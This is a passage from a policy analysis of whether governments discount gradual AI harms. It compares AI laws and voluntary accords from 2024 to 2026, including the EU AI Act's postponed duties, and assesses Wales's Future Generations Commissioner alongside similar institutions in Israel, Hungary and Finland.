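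The 2026 results don't support a strong version of that fear. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly all the statewide races. A national swing to the Democrats explains some of this, and Musk's aims went beyond AI. Still, rich donors could not simply buy the result when voters were paying attention.

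If the argument about erosion is right, workers would first lose their leverage over employers, then the leverage they have because the state depends on their taxes, and finally their influence as voters. They would have the most power to force a policy investment early on, when there was the least evidence of harm. This order is a plausible guess, since nobody has yet observed the process.

### Competition between countries

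Another view is that rivalry between countries limits what any government can do, whatever its voters and companies want. Opponents of stricter AI rules argue that the rules would shift growth to China, as Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports. Kulveit and colleagues also cite this rivalry as a reason limits on AI may not last.

A union that keeps robots out of its own factories could still lose jobs if production moves elsewhere, and Hyundai's Korean union faces this risk. The company plans to introduce its robots first at its electric-car plant in the United States, in 2028, according to The Asia Business Daily. The union already fears that production will move there, according to The Free Press Journal's *Hyundai Motor Labour Union Vows To Block Humanoid Robots Without Prior Approval* (2026).

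This reasoning applies much better to carmaking than to courts, because Koreans can buy American cars but cannot take a benefits appeal to an American judge. Keeping human judges and benefits officials costs taxpayers money, which may weaken exporters a little, but no foreign competitor can take over their work. If foreign competition were the main obstacle to action, governments would protect human decisions in courts and benefits offices fairly readily and hold back mainly in export industries. If they neglected both, domestic politics or inattention would be a better explanation.

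Competition with foreign rivals has not stopped the American government from restraining its own companies. In June 2026 it halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS, and Axios reports that the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company. Officials who worry about foreign rivals may want such controls to keep those rivals from gaining a dangerous ability, but they have no similar reason to protect caseworkers.

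Some politicians argue that protecting workers helps a country to compete. Kelly and Fitzpatrick said that American competitiveness depends on workers benefiting from AI. That may be true while AI makes skilled people more productive, but competitiveness gives companies no reason to keep people whom AI can fully replace.

Competition also strengthens companies in domestic politics, because they can threaten to invest elsewhere. Opponents of the Californian bill on electricity costs said it would stunt data centre growth in the state. Such warnings can be accurate, but companies have an interest in exaggerating them. Leading the Future objects to a patchwork of state rules and wants a single national framework. A strict national law would remove the patchwork, so if the network opposed that law too, its reason would have to be the cost to its donors or competition with China.

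## What governments have done about sudden and gradual AI harms

If governments discount gradual AI risk, we would expect them to act sooner against sudden harms, such as a cyberattack, than against a slow loss of human influence. We would also expect time inconsistency, where governments approve measures against the slow harm for a later date and then drop them as the date approaches. The AI laws and agreements of 2024 to 2026 allow a rough check of both predictions.

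If governments prefer to act on sudden harms, that alone would not prove that they discount the future. An AI-assisted biological attack may be no closer in time than a gradual loss of human influence, but people find it easier to imagine and to blame on somebody. Broken government promises are better evidence of discounting, provided that nothing else changed between the promise and the decision to break it.

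### Twelve measures compared

In the table, a harm counts as sudden if it would happen at an identifiable moment, and gradual if it would build up as people lose work, skills or a part in decisions. Measures marked "partly gradual" mainly aim at something else, usually preventing errors or bias, but could also keep people involved.

| Measure | Harm addressed | Who pays, and when | Start | Binding? |
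|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Partly gradual | Makers and users of the systems, once the duties start | December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes |
| EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child abuse material | Sudden | AI providers, at once | December 2026 | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Sudden | Developers of the most advanced models, at once | January 2026 | Yes |
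| New York's RAISE Act | Sudden | The same developers, from 2027 | January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois's AI Safety Measures Act | Sudden | The same developers, from 2027 | January 2027; audits January 2028 | Yes |
| US order on government access to new models | Sudden | Developers that volunteer | June 2026 | No |
| White House accord | Sudden | Six signatory companies, with no deadline | September 2026 | No |
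| California's limits on AI in firing and discipline (SB 947) | Partly gradual | Employers, from 2027 | July 2027 | Yes |
| California's notices of layoffs due to automation (SB 951) | Gradual | Employers, from 2027 | January 2027 | Yes, but only to disclose |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Partly gradual | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Due February 2026, then June 2026 | Replaced before it started |
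| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Loosens a safeguard against gradual harm | People subject to automated decisions, if they lose out later | In stages from 2025 | Yes |
| China's rules on labelling AI-made content | Partly gradual | AI services and online platforms, at once | September 2025 | Yes |

Another person could reasonably code several rows differently. China's labels might protect people from fraud, which is sudden, or from a slow loss of trust in what they read. The abuse of sexual images harms each victim at a particular time, but the harm can also accumulate across a society. Recoding these rows would change the totals, but still none of the measures would mainly aim to preserve human influence over the economy and the state.

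The choice of measures for the table matters more than how they were coded. American states passed 131 AI laws in 2025, according to a trade group's count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that most state AI laws deal with bias, discrimination or the deception of consumers, so catastrophes take up a larger share of the table than of state legislation. The table also includes only one British and one Chinese measure, so it provides little evidence about either country.

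### What governments ask of AI developers

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. The three laws focus on the most severe harms, including help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

An Illinois law will require large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). From 2028 they must also pay an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

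Reporting duties with fixed deadlines suit sudden harms. A company can report a break-in within 72 hours, but when a welfare office gradually loses the ability to work without AI, there is no clear date when the deadline would start.

Legislators can weaken laws against sudden harm too, as New York's did before the RAISE Act took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with legislators, and signed them in March 2026. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and a developer now counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE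 Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company at that threshold, the maximum first fine fell from 2% of a year's revenue to 0.2%.

The US federal government has relied on voluntary cooperation from AI companies. In July 2024, Apple joined 15 other companies that had made voluntary safety commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). President Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed his own, inviting developers to let officials examine their strongest models for up to 30 days before launch. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing, The Next Web reported.

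The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. It names cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into other systems, but creates no legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

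Congress had not replaced these promises with a general law on frontier AI by the end of November 2026. In one exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

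The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, also concerns advanced models. As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave states free to regulate businesses that use AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States could therefore no longer copy Illinois's audits but could still copy California's workplace rules. In November one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand.

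### Rules that keep people in decisions

California's rule on firing comes closest to a law against gradual loss of human influence. From July 2027, an employer that relies mainly on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the result, using the data behind it or other evidence such as witness interviews. If the person cannot do so, the employer cannot use the result, according to the National Law Review. The law's sponsor, State Senator Jerry McNerney, said AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around", according to ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’*.

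Legislators weakened the bill as it moved through the legislature. They removed workers' right to sue for damages and gave workers a description of their data instead of access to a year of it, according to the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, skipping it saves $100, so the penalty alone deters only employers who think they have more than a one-in-five chance of paying it. Public prosecutors can seek other remedies, which may deter more employers.

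McNerney argued for the law mostly by pointing to present harms. His office cited software that had led employers to fire people by mistake, and he stressed that AI systems are prone to error and bias. This argument will weaken if the systems become more accurate than managers. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people would hand over the most decisions at that point, so a rule that legislators justify by machine error might lose support when it is most needed to preserve human influence.

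Human approval can also become a formality. The California duty applies only when an employer relies "primarily" on the system, so an employer might claim that the system was one input among several. The European Commission's draft guidance focuses on how much the system actually influences an employment decision. Having a human formally make the decision does not necessarily take the system out of the high-risk category, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026).

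California also restricted the use of AI in licensed professions. Hospitals may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that lawyers may not fully hand over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI. Office workers without a licence gained protection against careless dismissal, but their employers can still replace them with AI.

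The layoff notices could at least make the replacement of workers easier to measure. They must list the occupations affected, the tasks the employer is automating and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. That would supply a few of the statistics Kulveit and colleagues want, though employers may blame a weak economy to avoid filing a notice.

The rules for AI in courts and welfare offices mostly start later or protect people less. The EU AI Act classifies AI that helps judges or decides who qualifies for public benefits as high-risk, so a person must be able to oversee it. Legislators wrote in the Act's preamble that humans should still make the final decision in court, but the oversight duties don't start until December 2027. Until then, EU data protection law, which has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018, gives people some protection.

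China's Supreme People's Court told judges in December 2022 that AI must not decide cases in their place. But Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so keeping human judges there protects citizens' influence less than it would in independent courts.

Britain, by contrast, passed the Data (Use and Access) Act, which widened the legal grounds on which organisations, including public ones, can fully automate significant decisions, mostly where no sensitive data are involved. People can still contest such a decision and ask for human intervention, if they know they can. An agency saves staff time immediately, while any loss of human control would come later, which is the reverse of a policy investment. The choice is consistent with a government that discounts future harm, but also with one that expects no such loss.

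### Postponed duties in Europe and Colorado

The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI duties looks like a clear case of time inconsistency. The AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties for AI in areas such as recruitment, policing and the courts were due two years later. On 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, a new law postponed them by 16 months. It also gave makers of AI in products such as toys and medical devices an extra year, until August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, so companies had some warning.

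The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives three reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date risked raising costs too much. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) supports the first reason, reporting that the Commission published the first official standard for the Act, on quality management, only in autumn 2026. Without it, companies would have had to work out for themselves how to comply.

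However, governments are partly to blame for being unprepared, because setting up national authorities was their job. A government can delay preparing and then cite its unreadiness as a reason to delay the duty, so unreadiness does not rule out present bias.

The same regulation weakened companies' duty, in force since February 2025, to ensure that their staff understood the AI they used. This duty directly affects whether people keep the skills to supervise machines. Legislators found it too burdensome, particularly for smaller firms, and now require companies only to support such learning. The duty needed no technical standard, so cost explains the change better than unreadiness does.

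Delaying the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems also exempts more of them. Systems already on the market when the duties start fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A company that starts selling recruitment software in 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged after the duties start. The 2024 Act gave older systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply, so the duties may not apply to some welfare offices for several years.

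Legislators were much faster with the ban on systems that make sexual images without consent, which applied about four months after the regulation took effect. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a general image tool can fall under the ban if its safeguards are inadequate, and that providers have to judge adequacy case by case. Legislators were therefore willing to act without waiting for an official standard when the victims were easy to identify. But a ban on one kind of image is also simpler than rules for every recruitment tool and court system, so the comparison cannot show whether identifiable victims or simplicity explains the speed.

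Colorado went further and abandoned its rules. Its 2024 AI Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators postponed it to the end of June. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, complained that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

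Before the law was replaced, Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had taken legal action against it, and a federal order had threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI rules. This pressure could explain the replacement but not the postponement, which happened earlier. Present bias and industry lobbying are both plausible reasons for the postponement.

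Neither case has a good comparison outside AI. In 2023, EU legislators also gave makers of older medical devices several more years to meet new rules, largely because there were too few bodies to certify the devices, even though unsafe devices are not really a gradual harm. If the EU often postpones complicated rules, its delay on AI is weak evidence of how it treats gradual risk. A proper test would compare how often legislators postpone AI rules with how often they postpone similar rules for other products.

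### How long each duty had to wait

Start dates tell a slightly different story from the postponements. The table orders seven duties by the time between becoming law and taking effect.

| Duty | Harm | Became law | Starts | Wait | What it had to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California frontier law | Sudden | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 months | Nothing major |
| EU ban on sexual-image systems | Sudden | July 2026 | December 2026 | 4 months | Nothing major |
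| Illinois incident reports | Sudden | July 2026 | January 2027 | 6 months | Nothing major |
| California checks on firing | Partly gradual | September 2026 | July 2027 | 9 months | Nothing major |
| New York RAISE Act | Sudden | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 months | A new state office |
| Illinois audits | Sudden | July 2026 | January 2028 | 18 months | Qualified auditors |
| EU high-risk duties for jobs and courts | Partly gradual | August 2024 | December 2027 | 40 months | Standards and national authorities |

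The delays before these rules take effect correspond more closely to how much governments and companies had to build than to the type of harm. California gave employers less time to prepare for its checks on firing than Illinois gave developers for audits, although the audits address sudden harm. MultiState notes that the Illinois delay gives the safety community about a year and a half to develop auditing expertise. The EU's delay is by far the longest, but its rules also cover far more kinds of system than the American laws do.

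This pattern fits unreadiness better than discounting, but seven duties are too few to settle the matter. Without the EU row, only one duty would address gradual harm even partly. The last column also depends on judgement, since managers will need some training before they can properly check an automated decision.

### Cases against the discounting claim

Some governments have imposed costs to prevent harms that had not yet happened. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, when a catastrophe caused by a frontier model was still hypothetical. Any benefit may be years away, but the cost is small for companies with revenue above $500 million, and voters will barely notice it. The law therefore shows that governments will accept a small cost for a distant benefit, but not that they would accept a cost as large as that of a tax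 on AI.

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the use of AI to fire workers. According to Elletson, he agreed that unregulated automation could harm workers but wanted to see first how well forthcoming privacy rules worked. Less than a year later he signed a narrower version, the opposite of what time inconsistency predicts.

The 2026 law did have immediate benefits, however. Engadget reports that around one in four managers use AI often or all the time to help choose whom to lay off, so workers could expect protection as soon as the law took effect. Engadget describes Newsom as a possible 2028 presidential candidate who is presenting his state as a leader in AI regulation. Elections may have helped the bill, as Ogami's review found they did for some environmental policies.

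The EU also banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban took effect in February 2025, only six months after the AI Act itself. Manipulation is one way people could gradually lose influence over politics and culture. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is severe compared with the penalties in New York or Illinois. However, the ban covers deliberate abuses and would not stop people from choosing to rely on AI that treats them well.

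Better evidence will come when the European duties fall due again. Legislators fixed the new dates and did not tie them to the publication of standards, so late standards would not automatically excuse another delay. If standards and authorities are ready by December 2027 and the EU postpones anyway, a lack of readiness will not explain the delay. Illinois's audits start a month later and will provide a useful comparison. If legislators in both places back out, cost or lobbying is the more likely cause, since the audits address sudden harm. If only the EU does, the case that governments discount gradual harm becomes stronger, though companies would also have lobbied against the two laws with different intensity.

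## The Welsh commissioner and other institutions for future generations

Companies that wanted Europe to delay its AI rules could lobby for it, but many of the people who will live with the results in the 2040s are still children. A future-generations institution is a public body or legal duty meant to represent people who will live later. Wales has the most developed one, and its first ten years provide enough evidence to ask whether it changes decisions.

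### What the Welsh Act requires

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires 56 public bodies, including the Welsh ministers, councils and health boards, to pursue seven national goals, such as a healthier Wales and a more equal Wales. Each body sets its own objectives, which must contribute as much as possible to the goals, and must take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. Private companies have no duties under the Act.

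Public bodies must also follow five "ways of working", which the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee's *Fit for the Future?* (2026) summarises (the Senedd is the Welsh Parliament):

- **Long-term:** balance short-term needs against the need to protect long-term ones.
- **Prevention:** act to stop problems from occurring or getting worse.
- **Integration:** consider how the body's objectives affect the goals and the work of other bodies.
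- **Collaboration:** work with others who could help to meet the objectives.
- **Involvement:** include the people who have an interest, in all their diversity.

These rules govern how a body makes a decision but leave the choice to the body. A council that considered the long term, consulted residents and then closed a youth centre to balance its budget could still have complied with them.

The Act also created a Future Generations Commissioner, whom the Welsh ministers appoint and fund. Sophie Howe was the first, and Derek Walker has held the post since 2023. His deputy told the committee that Wales has three types of commissioner. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, can enforce legal standards. Champions defend the rights of a group, such as children. Promoters, the weakest type, advise and encourage, and Walker is one of them.

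His strongest power is to review a public body under section 20 of the Act. The body has to take part and hand over information unless another law forbids it. It must then take all reasonable steps to follow his recommendations, unless it is satisfied that there is a good reason not to or it chooses another course of action. It also has to publish its response. In practice, a body can refuse if it explains why, and Walker told the committee that bodies do not have to deliver what he recommends.

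By March 2026 there had been only two such reviews, both by Howe. One looked at how public bodies buy goods and services, and the other at the Welsh Government itself. Howe said the threat of a review had sometimes been enough to get a body to act, but reviews are expensive. The commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or roughly 5p for every £1,000. Howe's office used to save money for reviews from one year to the next. Walker says a change in accounting rules has stopped this, so he would have to ask ministers for extra money to investigate them.

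### The motorway at Newport

People most often credit the Act with the cancellation of a motorway. The M4, the busiest road in Wales, narrows at Newport, and the Welsh Government wanted to build a 14-mile relief road across the Gwent Levels, a protected wetland. Howe objected that the plan was an outdated, short-term solution (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2019). The inspector at the public inquiry concluded that the road was in the public interest, but the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it on 4 June 2019.

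Drakeford gave two reasons, the cost and the damage to the Gwent Levels and their wildlife. His cabinet had decided in April that it could not afford the project, which would cost £1.4 billion according to BBC News (2019). The decision letter, quoted in Highways Magazine's *M4 relief road plans dropped*, mentions other demands on the capital budget and uncertainty about the government's finances. Drakeford also gave the environmental damage more weight than the inspector had, according to AOL's *M4 relief road plans axed* (2019).

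Seven years later, people close to the decision still explain it differently. Walker says the Act helped protect the wetland and spare future generations a huge bill (Emily Price, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). Ken Skates, a former transport minister who now leads Welsh Labour, told the Senedd that the cost was prohibitive when ministers were preparing for a no-deal Brexit (Groves, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road*).

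In 2009, before the Act, Welsh ministers dropped an earlier version of the same road because its cost had risen to about £1 billion, so they evidently did not need the Act to reject an expensive motorway. The Act may have had more influence on Drakeford's second reason, because it gave Howe an official position from which to object and Drakeford a legal basis for considering later generations. But wildlife law already protected the Gwent Levels sites, and any minister would have had to take that into account. The Act probably had a modest influence on the decision.

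The cancellation is also an easy test of whether a government will act for the long term, because the government avoided spending £1.4 billion by doing so. Drivers still faced years of traffic jams, and ministers wrote off more than £100 million of preparatory work. A harder test would be a measure that protected future people but took money from that year's budget.

The decision has lasted so far, but no law protects it. Labour lost power in May 2026, and in October it proposed a Senedd motion calling for work to begin on a relief road. The motion passed with the votes of Reform UK and the Conservatives. The new Plaid Cymru government had ruled out reviving Labour's scheme, but it has ordered an 18-month study of other road-based solutions (Welsh Government, *Plans for third Menai crossing and roads-based solution for M4 around Newport*). Walker wants any new plan to pass "the future generations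 test", but he has no power to block one. Transport campaigners warn that the financial and environmental concerns behind the cancellation remain (Mansfield, 2026, *Campaigners condemn Labour's U-turn over M4 relief road*).

### What auditors and the Senedd found

The Auditor General for Wales has to check how public bodies apply the Act. In *No time to lose* (2025), he concluded that it was changing conversations and influencing longer-term planning, but was not driving the system-wide change its supporters intended. Some bodies had given it little or no explicit consideration. His duties cover how a body sets its objectives and takes steps towards them, but not how it is meeting the legislation more broadly.

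The Senedd committee reached a similar conclusion in March 2026, after taking evidence from dozens of organisations and nearly 350 members of the public. It found good practice in places but little change across the system. The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which officials adopt the Act's vocabulary without changing how they work. Anwen Elias of Aberystwyth University reported evidence that public bodies had made no changes, or only simple ones, to how they involve people. The Caerphilly Observer reported that Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the committee, called the Act vague and feared it could become a bureaucratic exercise.

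Some of the change seems to depend on individuals. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Section 20 Review* of the Welsh Government found that success so far had come more from leadership and commitment than from established processes. That is a concern for a law about the long term, because progress may not last when those leaders leave.

Prevention is the part of the Act closest to policy investment, and the part the committee thought most urgently needed improvement. Walker had recommended that ministers reserve part of the budget for prevention and increase that share over time. They refused, arguing that public bodies should be free to manage their own money and that prevention is hard to separate from other spending. The committee did not accept this argument. A sports body told the committee that decision-makers under financial pressure too often cut services the law does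 not require, even when those services do long-term good.

Walker's work suggests that health boards spend less than 5% of their budgets on prevention, according to Nation.Cymru's *Commissioner warns that ‘your postcode could cost you 19 years’* (2026). Public Health Wales estimates that preventive measures can return as much as £14 for every £1, although that figure describes the best cases, not the average. Ministers still haven't set aside money for prevention after ten years under a legal duty to think about it. Annual budgets and the pressure to treat people who are already ill are more plausible as the main reasons than voters, few of whom know how a health board divides its budget.

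The commissioner's influence is easier to see in smaller matters. In 2025 he made 50 recommendations, and 50 of the 56 bodies replied. According to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can* (2026), bodies have adopted 22% of the recommendations and accepted another 30%. All 13 local partnerships that coordinate public services are now assessing climate risks, up from half before his report. The number of bodies that the Living Wage movement accredits for paying its recommended wage, which is above the legal minimum, rose from 12 to 19, according to London Loves Business' *Low-paid Welsh workers cannot afford to face the next economic shock*.

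It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Campaigners also press employers to pay the living wage, and worsening weather gives councils their own reasons to study climate risk. Howe and other witnesses told the committee that it is hard to show that the Act caused a particular decision. Higher wages also benefit workers immediately, so the wage increases show that public bodies will sometimes follow the commissioner's advice, but not that they will do so when the benefit is distant.

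### Why the courts have not enforced it

Nobody has successfully used the Act to overturn a decision by a public body. In 2019 parents relied partly on the Act when they tried to stop a council in south Wales from closing a secondary school. A High Court judge refused to let that argument go ahead, finding that the Act sets a general and aspirational target for public bodies and that judicial review was the wrong way to enforce it. Attempts to use the Act against planning decisions on fast-food outlets have also failed, according to evidence given to the committee.

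Caer Smyth, a legal academic at Cardiff University, thinks some of the duties could still be enforceable, such as the duty to take account of the five ways of working. Courts have long enforced similar duties in environmental law. But these duties are procedural, so a court could at most cancel a decision because the public body had not considered the right things. The body could then consider them properly and make the same decision again.

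The absence of stronger rights was deliberate. Jane Hutt, the minister responsible at the time, told the committee that the Act was meant to encourage better decisions and did not give people legally enforceable rights. Supporters of this approach fear that enforcement would lead officials to do only the minimum their lawyers advised. Critics think the Act is ineffective without it. The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and proposed, as a compromise, that the commissioner be able to bring legal challenges against decisions that conflict with the Act's goals. It also wanted the Senedd, not ministers, to appoint and fund the commissioner.

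The election of May 2026 made a different party responsible for these proposals. Labour had governed Wales for 27 years and had passed the Act, so this was the first government without Labour since the Act became law. Plaid Cymru had promised to review the Act with the commissioner's help and make its effects measurable. The committee wants draft findings by June 2027 and any changes in place before the next election, in 2030. The Act has survived the change of government so far, but it is unclear whether it will gain any power. The Senedd's terms have also shortened from five years to four, so the commissioner and the auditors must produce their main reports more often, with little spare capacity.

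### The commissioner on AI

AI is one focus of Walker's work on the economy. His most prominent intervention came in November 2026, when he asked the Welsh Government to stop approving new AI data centres until it had published national guidance. Stephen Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that Walker wanted public assessments of the centres' effects on water, energy, land and wildlife, early involvement of local communities, and measures to share the economic benefits. In a poll he commissioned, 66% of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' use of natural resources.

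In its reply, the government did not agree to a pause. It said it was already preparing a planning policy and would publish an update by the end of the year, and that existing planning rules applied in the meantime. If the guidance is strict, Walker can take credit, but it will be hard to tell how much he influenced it. The Scottish Parliament voted for national planning guidance for data centres in September 2026, even though Scotland has no such commissioner.

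Walker's call concerns the resources that AI uses and barely addresses the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Neighbours can see a data centre, and engineers can measure its effects on rivers and the electricity grid. If a health board gradually came to depend on software to decide which patients to see first, residents would find the change much harder to notice and object to.

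The Act could apply to that second case. A health board that wanted to replace its appointments staff with AI would have to consider the long-term effects and involve the people affected. It might conclude that it should keep some staff who could do the work if the software failed. The Act would also allow the board to replace everyone, provided it had thought the decision through. Walker could recommend otherwise after a section 20 review, and the board could explain why it disagreed.

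Welsh ministers control planning, schools and the health service, but the UK Parliament controls most taxes and employment law. Wales therefore could not introduce a token tax or restrict dismissals by private employers, even if its government planned for the long term.

The usual argument for a commissioner, that unborn people cannot speak for themselves, is weaker here. One of the pupils who questioned Walker about data centres was 14. If the loss of influence takes 15 or 20 years, she will be 29 or 34 by then and will have been able to vote in Senedd elections since she was 16. A commissioner could still help her, because voters can fail to notice a gradual harm.

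### Israel, Hungary and Finland

Other countries tried similar institutions before Wales. Their powers differed a lot, as did their survival.

| Institution | Strongest power | What happened to it | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | Could demand information and time to comment on bills, which could delay them | Parliament appointed one commissioner, in 2001, and let the post lapse in 2006 | Individual interventions, but no overall measure |
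| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations | Could investigate complaints about environmental damage and take part in court cases | Created in 2007, reduced to a deputy in 2012 | Individual environmental cases, but no overall measure |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Writes parliament's reply to a government report on the future | Temporary from 1993, permanent since 2000 | Regular foresight reports, hard to connect to particular laws |
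| Wales's commissioner | Can review a public body and make it explain why it rejects his recommendations | In place since 2016 | Modest changes, according to auditors and the Senedd |

Israel's commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could ask a parliamentary committee for time to prepare an opinion on a bill, which could amount to a threat when the committee was in a hurry. Legislators complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work. They did not replace him when his term ended, and later repealed the law that created the post. The academics Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop cited this case to the Senedd committee as a warning against making a commissioner too powerful.

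Hungary's case looks similar but fits that lesson less well. Under a new constitution, a single commissioner for fundamental rights replaced several ombudsmen. The ombudsmen for future generations and for minorities became the commissioner's deputies, and a new authority replaced the data protection ombudsman. Parliament was weakening independent supervision in general, so it might have demoted the ombudsman for future generations even if the role had had much less power. The constitution also contains a duty, enforceable by judges, to protect natural resources for future generations. After Hungary's president challenged a law that would have let people drill wells without a permit, the Constitutional Court used this duty in 2018 to stop it, which an adviser could not have done alone.

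Finland's committee has lasted longest. Its 17 MPs discuss subjects such as new technology and the ageing population and rarely handle bills. They threaten nobody's legislation, and parliament is unlikely to think of its own members as outsiders. But because the committee works with ideas at an early stage, it is very difficult to find a law that would have been different without it.

These cases suggest that a body with the power to obstruct legislators can survive only as long as those legislators tolerate it. But four institutions are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in many ways besides their powers.

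### The UN declaration and the EU

In September 2024 the members of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as part of the Pact for the Future. They promised to take account of the long-term effects of their decisions, make more use of foresight and manage the risks of new technologies. The declaration is not legally binding, and no court or official can enforce it. Governments plan to review progress in 2028. Until then, its main effect is that campaigners can cite a text their governments have already approved.

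Glenn Micallef has been the European commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, as well as youth, culture and sport, since December 2024. In 2025 the Commission brought together a panel of randomly chosen citizens to discuss intergenerational fairness and began work on a strategy. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, sees the subject rising on the EU's agenda. It is too early to measure any effect, but having a commissioner with this title did not prevent the Commission from proposing in November 2025 to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Commission may have thought the delay was justified because standards were late, in which case a stronger advocate for the future could reasonably have agreed.

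### Whether institutions can make democracies more farsighted

Boston does not expect any single institution to solve the problem. He favours many changes that would make governments consider the future in ordinary decisions, including regular reports on long-term finances, independent advice and laws that commit governments to targets. Officials and journalists would then keep asking about the long term whoever is in power, so no politician would have to be unusually brave.

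In *Future Publics* (2021), the political scientist Michael MacKenzie identifies four sources of short-termism: short-sighted voters, politicians who need to win the next election, powerful groups with short-term interests, and the absence of future people. He argues that none of them is an unavoidable feature of democracy, and that better public deliberation could weaken them all. He proposes, among other things, a second chamber of parliament made up of ordinary citizens chosen at random. They would not need to seek re-election or raise campaign money, and they would have time to study a problem together.

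A chamber of randomly chosen members would remove the electoral incentive more completely than a commissioner can. But lobbyists could still offer its members something, such as a job afterwards, and members who never face voters are harder to hold responsible for a bad decision. No country has given such a chamber the power to pass laws, so nobody knows how large these problems would be.

Critics of institutions for future generations object that they are too weak, which the Welsh evidence largely supports. Giving them more power, however, strengthens another objection, that they are undemocratic. Future people cannot choose, correct or dismiss a commissioner, so in practice the commissioner decides what future people would want.

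In the dispute over the M4, Walker thinks that later generations need the wetland and better public transport. The parties that voted for a relief road in 2026 think that Wales also needs a stronger economy, and some of them would say that future workers will benefit from it. Both positions concern the long term, and nobody can ask future generations which they prefer. A commissioner with a veto would have overruled a majority of elected members, whereas one who can only give advice has to persuade them.

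The third objection is that a parliamentary majority can abolish the institution, as Israel's did. Public support would make that harder, but the Senedd committee found that most people in Wales know little about the Act. Graham Smith, a political scientist who has studied such offices, argues that they should work closely with citizens' assemblies, which could give them more legitimacy. Wales did something like this in 2014, when a national conversation called "The Wales We Want" helped shape the Act. The committee wants another such conversation by the end of 2029.

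### Speaking for people who do not exist yet

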